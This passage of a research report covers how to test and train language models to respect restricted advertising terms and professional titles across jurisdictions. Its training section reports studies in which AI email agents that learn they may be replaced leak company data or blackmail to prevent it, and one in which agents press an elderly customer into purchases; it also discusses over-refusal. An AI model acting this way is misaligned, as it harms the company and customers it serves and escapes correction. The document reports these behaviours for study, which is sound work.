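| Right on 90 unlawful and 80 lawful items | 10% | 20% | 70–80% |

The last model makes 10 errors on unlawful items and 20 on lawful ones. If every error falls in a different pair, 30 pairs fail and pair accuracy is 70 per cent. If the 10 unlawful errors all fall in pairs whose lawful item is also wrong, only 20 pairs fail and pair accuracy is 80 per cent. More generally, if *u* and *l* are the shares of unlawful and lawful items that the model gets right:

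max(0, u + l − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(u, l)

Ordinary accuracy would be 85 per cent for this model and 50 per cent for the one that always avoids the term. The 50 per cent overstates the second model's ability, because that model has not shown that it can tell the two cases apart.

A company still needs the two separate rates because pair accuracy weights both mistakes equally, while an unlawful promise in a fund brochure could cost the company far more than a missing adjective on a honey jar.

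With 100 pairs, a result of 75 per cent has a margin of error of plus or minus about eight points. That is precise enough to reject a poor model, but distinguishing between two good ones may take several hundred pairs.

A test can reward a model for avoiding questions. In EADC, Zhang and colleagues' test of unstated legal risks, a program that returned only empty replies would earn the 40 points for leaving out prohibited content. Ten of the 24 models scored below 40 overall.

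### Holding out wordings, terms, jurisdictions and families of rules

To find out whether fine-tuning on restricted terms helps with cases the model hasn't seen, a tester can keep progressively larger parts of the data out of training.

| Held out | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | "Guaranteed return" | "Your money can't shrink" |
| Terms | "Psychologist" and "nurse" | "Architect" |
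| Jurisdictions | Ontario, Britain and Australia | Alberta |
| Families of rules | Titles and health claims | Certification marks |

Answers can easily leak between the training and test sets. A tester who holds out "engineer" must also hold out "ingénieur" and "P.Eng." Both items in a pair must stay in the same set, so if the tester holds out Alberta, the whole pair comparing Toronto with Calgary must go into the test set. Yang and colleagues took similar care with the facts in CrossLex, but they probably let the same legal issues appear in both training and testing.

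The last two rows need particular care because a model can't learn from Ontario's statute that Alberta has an exemption for software engineers. If a fine-tuned model gives the exemption without the rule in the prompt, it probably learned it in pretraining, so the tester should give the original model the same test and compare the results. The tester should also test each held-out jurisdiction with the rule in the prompt, to see whether training on other jurisdictions has made the model better at applying an unfamiliar rule.

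Researchers have used splits like these for other policies. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) trained a small model to judge whether an AI agent's actions followed a policy, leaving one of five domains out of training each time. Accuracy was about 93 per cent on the domains used in training and averaged 90.8 per cent on the omitted domain. The domains included shopping, maps and Reddit. Their policies may have resembled one another more than a title law resembles an organic standard. Also, 100 pairs would be too few to detect a gap that small.

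*AdaGuard* (2026) used a stricter split. Its held-out policies fell into 15 broad categories, none of which overlapped with the training data, but a language model sorted the policies. For restricted terms, a lawyer should decide what counts as a separate family of rules, because two rules can share a legal structure and have no vocabulary in common.

The held-out families should include rules with exceptions and cross-references. In *SafePyramid* (2026), models built to enforce whatever policy the operator supplies were competitive at the simplest level but performed far worse when rules depended on each other or belonged to an unfamiliar framework. A test made up only of plain bans could miss that weakness.

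### Disputed labels, dates and secrecy

Lawyers will disagree about some labels. One example is the label for an unlicensed developer in Toronto who uses the title "software engineer", because the regulator's guidance is stricter than the statute.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of disagreement. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documents for fictional AI systems, some of which broke the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s.

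Part of the disagreement came from two of the six raters, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient. Agreement rose to 0.786 without them. Checking each lawyer's average rating before compiling the answer key would reveal such a pattern. Marino and colleagues used the median rating when they scored models, which gives the disputed credit-scoring excerpt a 5 and hides the disagreement.

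Three lawyers from the jurisdiction could label each item and write down their reasons before discussing it. Items they agree on go into the main score. The rest should form a separate set, where the right answer is that the law is unsettled. Deleting that set would probably remove many implied claims and make the models look better than they are.

Every label should cite a provision, ruling or piece of guidance. The guidelines that Liu and colleagues used for Chinese shopping videos treat "best" as a violation but "best-in-class" as ordinary hype. A Chinese lawyer might reject that distinction, and without a citation nobody can tell where it came from.

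Labels also need a start date and, once the rule changes, an end date. A change in the law can create new test pairs. If Britain restricts the title "nurse" after its consultation, a sentence that is lawful before the start date may be unlawful after it. The tester can keep the old item and state the date in the prompt.

Most test questions should stay secret, since developers may train future models on anything published. Epstein released 30 of the 142 Australian questions. The models did slightly worse on these (68.3 per cent, against 72.0 on the secret ones), so there is no sign yet that publication helped them, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. Running the test still sends the secret questions to the model's provider, so the tester should use a service that doesn't let providers keep prompts.

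### Human and model graders

Having language models check the answer key is cheaper than hiring lawyers. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this kind of checking on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Many people had already judged which sentence in each pair was better, so they knew which labels people rejected.

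In English, three models asked to pick the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95 per cent of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught 9 to 20 per cent of the pairs with rejected labels, compared with 47 per cent for a single person. There were only 19 such pairs. In a larger French set, the gap was narrower: the models caught 38 to 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single person.

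The models' false alarms had a worse effect, because filtering on them discarded good questions that language models tend to get wrong. Tang and Qu had a model rate the sentences and flag doubtful pairs, then gave all the pairs to ten other language models. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. Removing every flagged pair raised their scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

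A model used to check a test's labels could make the same mistakes as the models being tested. If it wrongly treats "psychologist" as an unprotected title in Australia, for example, it could reject a correct label. Models can suggest which labels a lawyer should recheck, but they shouldn't decide which items to delete.

Grading a model's answers is better suited to automation. Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026) reports that its three AI judges agreed with human reviewers 96.7 per cent of the time on whether AI agents had broken EU law. The reviewers checked the judges' verdicts instead of judging each case independently, which may have raised the figure. The judges were also the same kinds of model as some of those tested.

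When violations are rare, a useless grader can still agree with lawyers on most drafts. If 5 of 100 drafts are unlawful, a grader that passes everything agrees with the lawyers 95 per cent of the time. A grader's violation rate can also look plausible when many of its flags are wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are unlawful, and the grader flags eight of them along with 5 per cent of the 90 lawful ones. Its violation rate will be 12.5 per cent, close to the true 10 per cent, but more than a third of its flags will be wrong. The tester should have lawyers grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, then report how many violations the grader caught and how many lawful drafts it flagged.

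Some models also grade leniently. In AIReg-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert rating on 113 of 120 excerpts, while o3 mini rated 54.2 per cent of all the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate on every other measure.

Simple scoring scripts need checking too. An earlier version of Ovcharov's scoring code marked Czech answers wrong if the model spelled them with accents, which understated some models' accuracy by up to 90 points. A script that treats "ingénieur" and "ingenieur" as different words would make a similar mistake in a test of Ontario's restricted terms.

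If a grader scores a corrected draft by its similarity to a reference answer, the tester should first check whether the similarity measure detects small legal changes. *LexFlip* (2026) provides 373 pairs for this purpose, based on sentences from two Quebec statutes. Each edit changes a sentence's legal effect but very few of its words, for instance by replacing "must" with "may" or "insured" with "insurer".

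### What existing compliance benchmarks leave untested

Four recent benchmarks measure legal ability or compliance more broadly. None of them is about restricted terms.

| Benchmark | What the model does | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| EADC, by Zhang and colleagues | Answers questions that contain hidden legal risks | Writing copy, correcting drafts |
| LARA, by Aithos | Acts as a company's agent under pressure to break EU law | Answering questions, correcting drafts, lawful requests |
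| Multi-Legal-Bench, by Ovcharov | Classifies court decisions and extracts the provisions they cite | All three tasks |
| AIReg-Bench, by Marino and colleagues | Rates documents against one article of the AI Act | Writing copy, rewriting what it finds unlawful |

The EADC benchmark draws on 13 Chinese and EU laws and guidelines about AI and data. Models wrote the questions and legal experts corrected them. Most models did worst on fairness, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored below 16 in all three risk categories. The questions often disguise a forbidden request with jargon or role-play. People who ask for an advertisement usually aren't hiding anything, so a good score doesn't show that a model would flag "probiotics" in its own draft.

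LARA is closer to the writing task, because its agents write to simulated customers and colleagues. In one scenario, a company tells its agent to sell upgrades to everybody, and an elderly customer then asks about a routine notification that has confused her. Every model pressed her to buy. Across ten scenarios, the twelve models complied with the law in 7 to 54 per cent of runs. A model that refused every request would have scored 100 per cent, because no scenario has a matching version in which the request is lawful.

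Aithos then reran the scenarios with the jurisdiction, the text of the law and examples of the forbidden conduct in the system prompt. According to *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, average compliance rose only from 31 to 44 per cent. As a commenter on the post noted, the company in each scenario was still telling the agent to do something unlawful. The result therefore reflects how agents handle conflicting instructions, and a company that wants lawful copy may see much higher compliance. A tester could add the same conflict to a few pairs by including both "always call our coaches psychologists" and an instruction to follow local law in the system prompt.

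Other benchmarks test particular claims. The advertising test by Kim and colleagues includes 331 items on financial products, 229 on medicines and health products, and 86 on food, along with lawful versions that look nearly the same. It is the best existing template for such pairs, but it uses only British rules, and the tested model has to judge an image.

In finance, *FinGuard* (2026) sorts unlawful replies into 35 types of violation. *ShiJianBench* (2026) fails an AI investment adviser for an entire conversation if the adviser promises a "guaranteed profit" or otherwise implies that returns are certain. This rule is sensible for shares, but read literally, it would also fail an adviser that correctly described the interest on a fixed-rate deposit as guaranteed.

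*How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (Garg and Fetzer, 2025) tested seven models in 21 languages on 1,975 health claims that the EU or Britain had authorised. The models had to say whether the evidence supported each claim, and were right about 97 per cent of the time in English and 89 per cent in Persian. Because every claim was authorised, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The test excluded claims that the official registers list as not authorised. A tester could include those as unlawful examples, and could ask about any claim whose status differs between the EU and Britain once for each jurisdiction.

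## Do these norms generalise, or must each be specified?

A developer whose model does badly on such a test could train it on a few general principles or supply every local rule. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on restricted terms. Most of the experimental evidence comes from other norms, such as safety warnings and the conduct of AI agents, so applying it to professional titles or health claims takes some guesswork.

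### The case for principles

Three principles cover many cases: don't claim credentials for anyone who lacks them, don't promise what the seller can't prove, and check local law before using a term that may be restricted. A model can follow the first two without knowing any statute. A chatbot that followed the first wouldn't have given Pennsylvania's investigator a licence number, and a copywriting model that followed the second would keep "guaranteed return" out of a share fund's brochure.

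Legislators who ban a meaning instead of particular words often start from the same principles. A model that understands why these rules exist may recognise a misleading slogan that no regulator has ruled on.

Principles also continue to apply when laws change. Britain may restrict the title "nurse", but an advertisement that calls an untrained carer a nurse misleads patients with or without that restriction.

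### The case for particulars

Which words a legislature restricts is partly an accident of history and politics. Nobody could deduce from a principle of honesty that Britain reserves "architect" but not "engineer", or that an engineering intern in Ontario may write "EIT" but not "engineer in training". A coach with a psychology degree can use the word "psychologist" in London but not in Melbourne, though the coach is equally honest in both cities.

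A model that relied only on honesty, checking whether each statement was true and provable, would approve some claims that the law prohibits. A supplement maker with excellent evidence for "supports immunity" still can't print it on a German label without authorisation. An Australian clinic can't advertise with reviews from its patients, even if they are genuine and unpaid.

Even norms that most people share need a lot of detail before anyone can apply them consistently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes written definitions for sorting conversations into categories such as harassment. The harassment definition alone is more than 300 lines long, and each rule settles a borderline case that would otherwise have no answer. These definitions are for content moderation, but a title-law test such as "implies that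 the speaker is registered" also has many borderline cases.

The instruction "check local law" is compatible with both the view that these norms generalise and the view that each must be specified. It names no jurisdiction, so a model can apply it anywhere, but it only helps if the model can find the relevant law.

### Ten thousand entries

Suppose a developer wants a model to handle 200 terms in 50 jurisdictions, which makes 200 × 50 = 10,000 entries. If principles predict 90 per cent of them correctly, the developer still has to supply 1,000 exceptions and keep them current. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

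A lawyer has to check all 10,000 entries at least once, not only the 1,000 exceptions, because nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong. At 15 minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours. If 3 per cent of the entries change each year, 300 need revising, and about 270 of those will be entries that the principles previously predicted correctly.

The 90 per cent score may also overstate how well the principles work. If 9,000 of the entries are unrestricted, a program that permits every term everywhere would also score 90 per cent, while getting all 1,000 restricted entries wrong.

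A table with a separate entry for each of 200 terms in each of 50 jurisdictions could be shortened where jurisdictions share law. If 27 of the jurisdictions are EU member states and 60 of the terms fall under EU-wide rules, 60 entries could replace 1,620, though national differences such as Italy's tolerance of "probiotic" would still require some separate entries. Conditions also add to the table. For example, the entry for "psychologist" in California has to cover university trainees, school psychologists and researchers as well as the general ban.

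A single company has a much easier task. Twenty terms in three markets make 60 entries, and at the same error rate, applying the principles would produce six errors. The company can pay a lawyer to check all 60 entries. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which markets its users will write for, so it has to deal with a set of entries closer to the full table.

### Training on the text of a policy

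OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early method for teaching a model written rules directly. Older methods used a company's safety policies only to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to work out the policy from the labels. Deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that refers to the policy itself:

1. Researchers put the relevant policy text in the system prompt, and a model writes its reasoning and an answer.
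2. They delete the policy text and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, as judged by another model that can read the policy.

OpenAI's o1, trained this way, resisted more attempts to trick it into harmful answers than GPT-4o did, and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI reported strong generalisation to safety scenarios unlike those in training, but gave no figure for it in the announcement.

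A model trained in this way on title laws could apply a rule that isn't in its prompt. But unlike OpenAI's policies, title laws come from many legislatures and contradict one another. The model would have to recall the rule for the right jurisdiction as well as the right subject, and CrossLex suggests that this is difficult for some models.

### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

Examples of good behaviour rarely show why it is good. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. Before fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things.

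The researchers then asked about subjects that the cheese conversations didn't cover. Although both copies had learned from the same examples, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Restricted terms could create the same ambiguity. If a developer fine-tunes a model on edits that remove "psychologist" from the web pages of unregistered coaches in Melbourne, the model could learn that Australia reserves the title for registered people, that coaches shouldn't call themselves psychologists anywhere, or that the word should always be avoided. All three lessons fit the data, but only the first would lead to the right edits for a coach in London. Training the model on documents that explain the Australian law might steer it towards the first lesson, but nobody has tried this.

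Li and colleagues also tested whether the method works on more serious behaviour. They trained models on documents about a specification, then on simple one-turn conversations. In the test, each model instead worked as a company's email agent, came across information that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

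| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning modelled on deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of example conversations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. With enough examples, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. If the same holds for restricted terms, explanatory documents would help most where examples are scarce, as they probably are for small jurisdictions.

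### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second in length. Both additions made the models behave better in the email tests.

Reasons did more than subrules to stop models from misusing a rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this misuse fell from 20 per cent with bare rules to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent with bare rules to 2 per cent with subrules and 0 per cent with reasons.

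This experiment is the most relevant to the dispute between principles and particulars, and it gives some support to each side. But a model could infer the right behaviour from the reasons behind the five rules. Explaining that Ontario wants to protect the public from unqualified engineers won't help a model deduce that "ingénieur" is reserved outright while "engineer" depends on context.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar result in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined chances to do harm, much like those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

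They then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These were much less like the tests, but produced the same improvement as the best earlier set with one twenty-eighth of the text. In a separate audit of general behaviour, these conversations also did better than transcripts that closely resembled the tests.

Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

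This kind of transfer could help with restricted terms. A model that has learned to explain to users why they can't use a title might also leave it out when writing their biographies. But the Anthropic experiments concern blackmail and sabotage, which a model can recognise as wrong without looking anything up.

### A negative result from OpenAI

Training on documents doesn't always transfer. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose good actions, another on the same number about systems that chose bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning.

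On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most tests of ordinary chat, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. On tests of agents, all three copies had similar average scores.

This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found that documents alone did much less than documents followed by matching conversations. OpenAI's documents were also scenarios about AI in general, not explanations of a particular specification, and its later training contained no safety examples. For restricted terms, Li and colleagues' finding suggests that training a model on articles about honest advertising may do little unless the model is also trained to write honest advertisements.

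### SAGE-Eval: from a known fact to a new situation

A model can have learned a fact and still fail to use it when the user doesn't ask about it. *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025) tested this with 10,428 scenarios based on 104 safety facts from reputable organisations, in seven areas such as medicine and outdoor activities. In one scenario, a user plans to pack melon balls for a ten-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. A good answer warns that melon balls are a choking hazard.

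The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed on 58 per cent of the facts. Performance was only weakly related to a model's general ability or the computing power used to train it. These models are old now, but the weak relationship is a reason not to assume newer ones have solved the problem.

SAGE-Eval's melon request resembles a request for a kombucha advertisement because neither user mentions the relevant rule. SAGE-Eval therefore supports the view that knowing a law isn't enough for a model to apply it. Its facts are easier to generalise in one respect, because the danger of melon balls, unlike advertising law, is the same in every country.

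Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tried to train models to use such facts unprompted. Their method starts with two copies of a model. The student sees only the user's question and writes an answer. The teacher, which never changes, sees the question along with the relevant safety fact, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's answer. Training reduces the difference between the two, which for each word (strictly, each token) is:

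δ = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gives "Absolutely!" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, δ is log(10), or about 2.3, and training makes the student less likely to begin that way.

Han and colleagues trained and tested models on different subject areas, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising warnings. On the new areas, their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three small models and about as well for the third.

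One could train a model on restricted terms in the same way by showing the teacher a law on professional titles and the student only a request for a biography. The model could then be tested on certification marks as the unfamiliar subject. Han and colleagues caution that their method adds no new knowledge, so a model might learn to mention laws it already knows but wouldn't learn about Alberta's exemption.

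### AUTOLAW: generated cases for Singapore law

If principles aren't enough, a developer can generate examples from the local rules. In *AUTOLAW*, Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2025) did this for five Singapore regulations, on alcohol, parking, chewing gum, smoking and the rapid transit system. They chose 25 violations and had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 scenarios containing them. Four small models recognised more than 76 per cent of these.

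GPT-3.5 then rewrote the scenarios to make the violations harder to spot. In one example, a commuter "sneaks a quick bite of a sandwich" on a train where eating is forbidden. On 3,150 of these harder scenarios, which resemble implied claims, the models' detection rates ranged from 3 to 52 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues next used *preference training*, which teaches a model to favour good answers over bad ones. They trained on 80 per cent of the scenarios and tested on the rest. F1 rose for every model they managed to train, and by 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

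The split was random, so the training and test sets probably contained the same 25 violations in different words. Among the splits a tester might use for restricted terms, this is the kind that holds out only wordings. The result shows that examples can teach a model a specific local rule, but not that learning about trains helps with a regulation the model hasn't seen. The scenarios were also written to contain violations, so a model could have improved its score just by answering "Yes" more often.

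For each new scenario, the full AUTOLAW system finds the most similar generated case, shows it to several models that did well on that case, and takes a vote. With five voters, it detected 85 to 90 per cent of Singapore violations, compared with 67 to 78 per cent for a simple vote among randomly chosen models.

Putting the wrong rule in the prompt can cause a model to miss a violation. In one scenario, a description of misconduct on a train was paired with a rule about alcohol. A model could correctly conclude that nobody had broken the alcohol rule and overlook the offence on the train. Similarly, a model given Ontario's rule on "professional engineer" might approve a web page that breaks the rule on "psychologist".

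### Changing one rule inside a model

*Model editing* changes a few of a trained model's parameters to replace one piece of knowledge, so it seems well suited to updating a model when a statute is amended. A successful edit must pass three tests, and the right-hand column shows what each would require if a developer taught a model about Alberta's exemption for software engineers.

| Test | What it measures | Example |
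|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The model gives the new answer | Says that anyone in Alberta may use "software engineer" |
| Generality | The change carries over to new situations | Leaves the title in a Calgary job advertisement |
| Locality | Unrelated knowledge stays the same | Still treats "P.Eng." as reserved, and Ontario as strict |

Nguyen and colleagues tried ten editing methods on Llama 3.1 with their Singapore scenarios. Nine badly damaged the model's answers. The tenth, WISE, scored well on reliability and generality but poorly on locality, probably because the edited model tended to answer "Yes" to everything.

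The locality test used reading-comprehension questions unrelated to Singapore. Such questions can reveal general damage to the model but not subtler errors, such as learning Alberta's exemption and then applying it in Toronto. A developer who edits a title rule should also test neighbouring jurisdictions.

Teaching a model a rule through ordinary training can fail to change what it does. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing traits it should have. Early versions became better at listing the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. A model might similarly recite Alberta's exemption for the title "software engineer" and still change it to "software developer" in a Calgary advertisement.

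*LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal reasoning, treats recall and application as separate skills. In one training task, the model completes the text of a provision from its name or number. In another, it reads a set of facts and lists every provision that applies.

### Long lists of rules in a prompt

A developer can avoid retraining by putting the exceptions in the system prompt, but models follow long lists poorly. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules covered things like length and the opening word, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every answer. The table shows how often each model followed all the rules at once.

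| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Part of the fall in compliance comes from multiplying probabilities, as it does with the five steps of retrieval. A model that follows each rule 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, follows all of 80 rules 20 per cent of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same general pattern, with models still fairly good at following individual instructions when they could no longer follow all of them.

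Multiplying the chances of following each rule explains only part of the drop in compliance. Claude Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 77 per cent of essays, but it did so in only 24 per cent. Some of the difference may be due to the task, since dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay.

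*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used a simpler task to isolate the effect of the number of rules. GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text. It could follow about 37 rules and still make 95 per cent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the words to replace were packed as densely as possible. Kutomanov also describes an earlier test that asked models to include up to 500 specified words in a business report. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68 per cent.

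A list of restricted terms should be easier to follow in one way, because most of its rules won't apply to a given draft. Many of the rules are also bans, and Kutomanov's review mentions a study in which a model followed bans almost as well when it had to do a second task at the same time. But a rule that restricts a title and has three exceptions is more complicated than a banned word, and none of these tests included conditions such as "unless the person works for a public university".

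Putting 1,000 exceptions in every prompt would be unwise. A company with 20 terms and three markets would have 60 entries, which might also be too many. If a draft for Munich contains two listed terms, software can add only the German rules for those two to the prompt. The draft would still need a separate check for implied claims.

Compliance can also depend on where the rules appear. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. A company should therefore test both positions on the model it uses.

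### When a ban crosses a border

Training a model to avoid a term in one jurisdiction may lead it to avoid the term everywhere. No published study seems to have measured this for restricted terms, but Google DeepMind's team saw a close parallel when they trained a model on examples of asking for clarification of vague questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

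The team's explanation is that too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" can teach a model to always do Y. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 training edits remove "psychologist" from pages in Australia and 50 leave it on pages in Britain. A model that always removes the word gets 95 per cent of the examples right without learning anything about jurisdictions. With 500 of each, always removing the word is right only half the time, so training pushes the model to take the jurisdiction into account.

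Training data, like a test, needs both lawful and unlawful examples for each country, or the model could learn to judge by the country's name alone.

Google DeepMind's team also used a model to look for patterns that appeared too often in the training data. They removed examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise and retrained, which reduced the share of answers that opened this way from 52 to 41 per cent. A similar search could reveal that a set of advertising edits almost always deletes something.

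Han and colleagues checked whether their safety training had a comparable side effect by giving the trained models harmless questions on the same subjects as the dangerous ones. Two models did at least as well as before, but the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It had become too cautious about only a few facts. A ban on a title could spread just as unevenly to other terms, and an average over many terms might hide the effect.

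A developer can test whether a restriction has spread beyond its jurisdiction by giving the model the same lawful requests before and after training. If training on Ontario's rules makes the model wrongly restrict "engineer" in 15 per cent of requests about London, England, up from 5 per cent, the Ontario ban has spread. Training a model to ask about the jurisdiction needs a similar check, because the model may start asking for a location when the task doesn't depend on one, such as writing a birthday card.

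### Local law in developers' specifications

Several large developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Li and colleagues present the two as examples of different approaches, with OpenAI relying more on clear rules and Anthropic more on values and judgement.

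The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule headed "Provide information without giving regulated advice", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It is a developer-level rule, so a business building a service on the model can change it but the service's users can't. The rule concerns what the model does for a user in fields such as medicine or law, and doesn't determine whether that user can put "psychologist" on a web page.

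The same version from OpenAI (2025) states that a model should follow instructions from users and businesses unless they fall into categories that call for refusal or extra caution. An instruction such as "call all our coaches psychologists" is therefore difficult for a model, because using the title this way is lawful in some places and an offence in others.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promises to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including changes made "due to local laws". This commitment to the public doesn't give a model the content of any local law. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Such clarity matters more for a chatbot's claims about itself than for a user's job title.

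General principles may work best for claims that are false everywhere, such as a chatbot's claim to hold a licence. Even for such claims, Diep's persona audit found that a general instruction to prioritise honesty was far less effective than a specific one about the model's true nature.

OpenAI also tests its models against the Model Spec, using the evaluations presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A high score would show that a model follows OpenAI's rules, but a business in Toronto would still have to supply Ontario's rule on "engineer" and test whether the model applies it.
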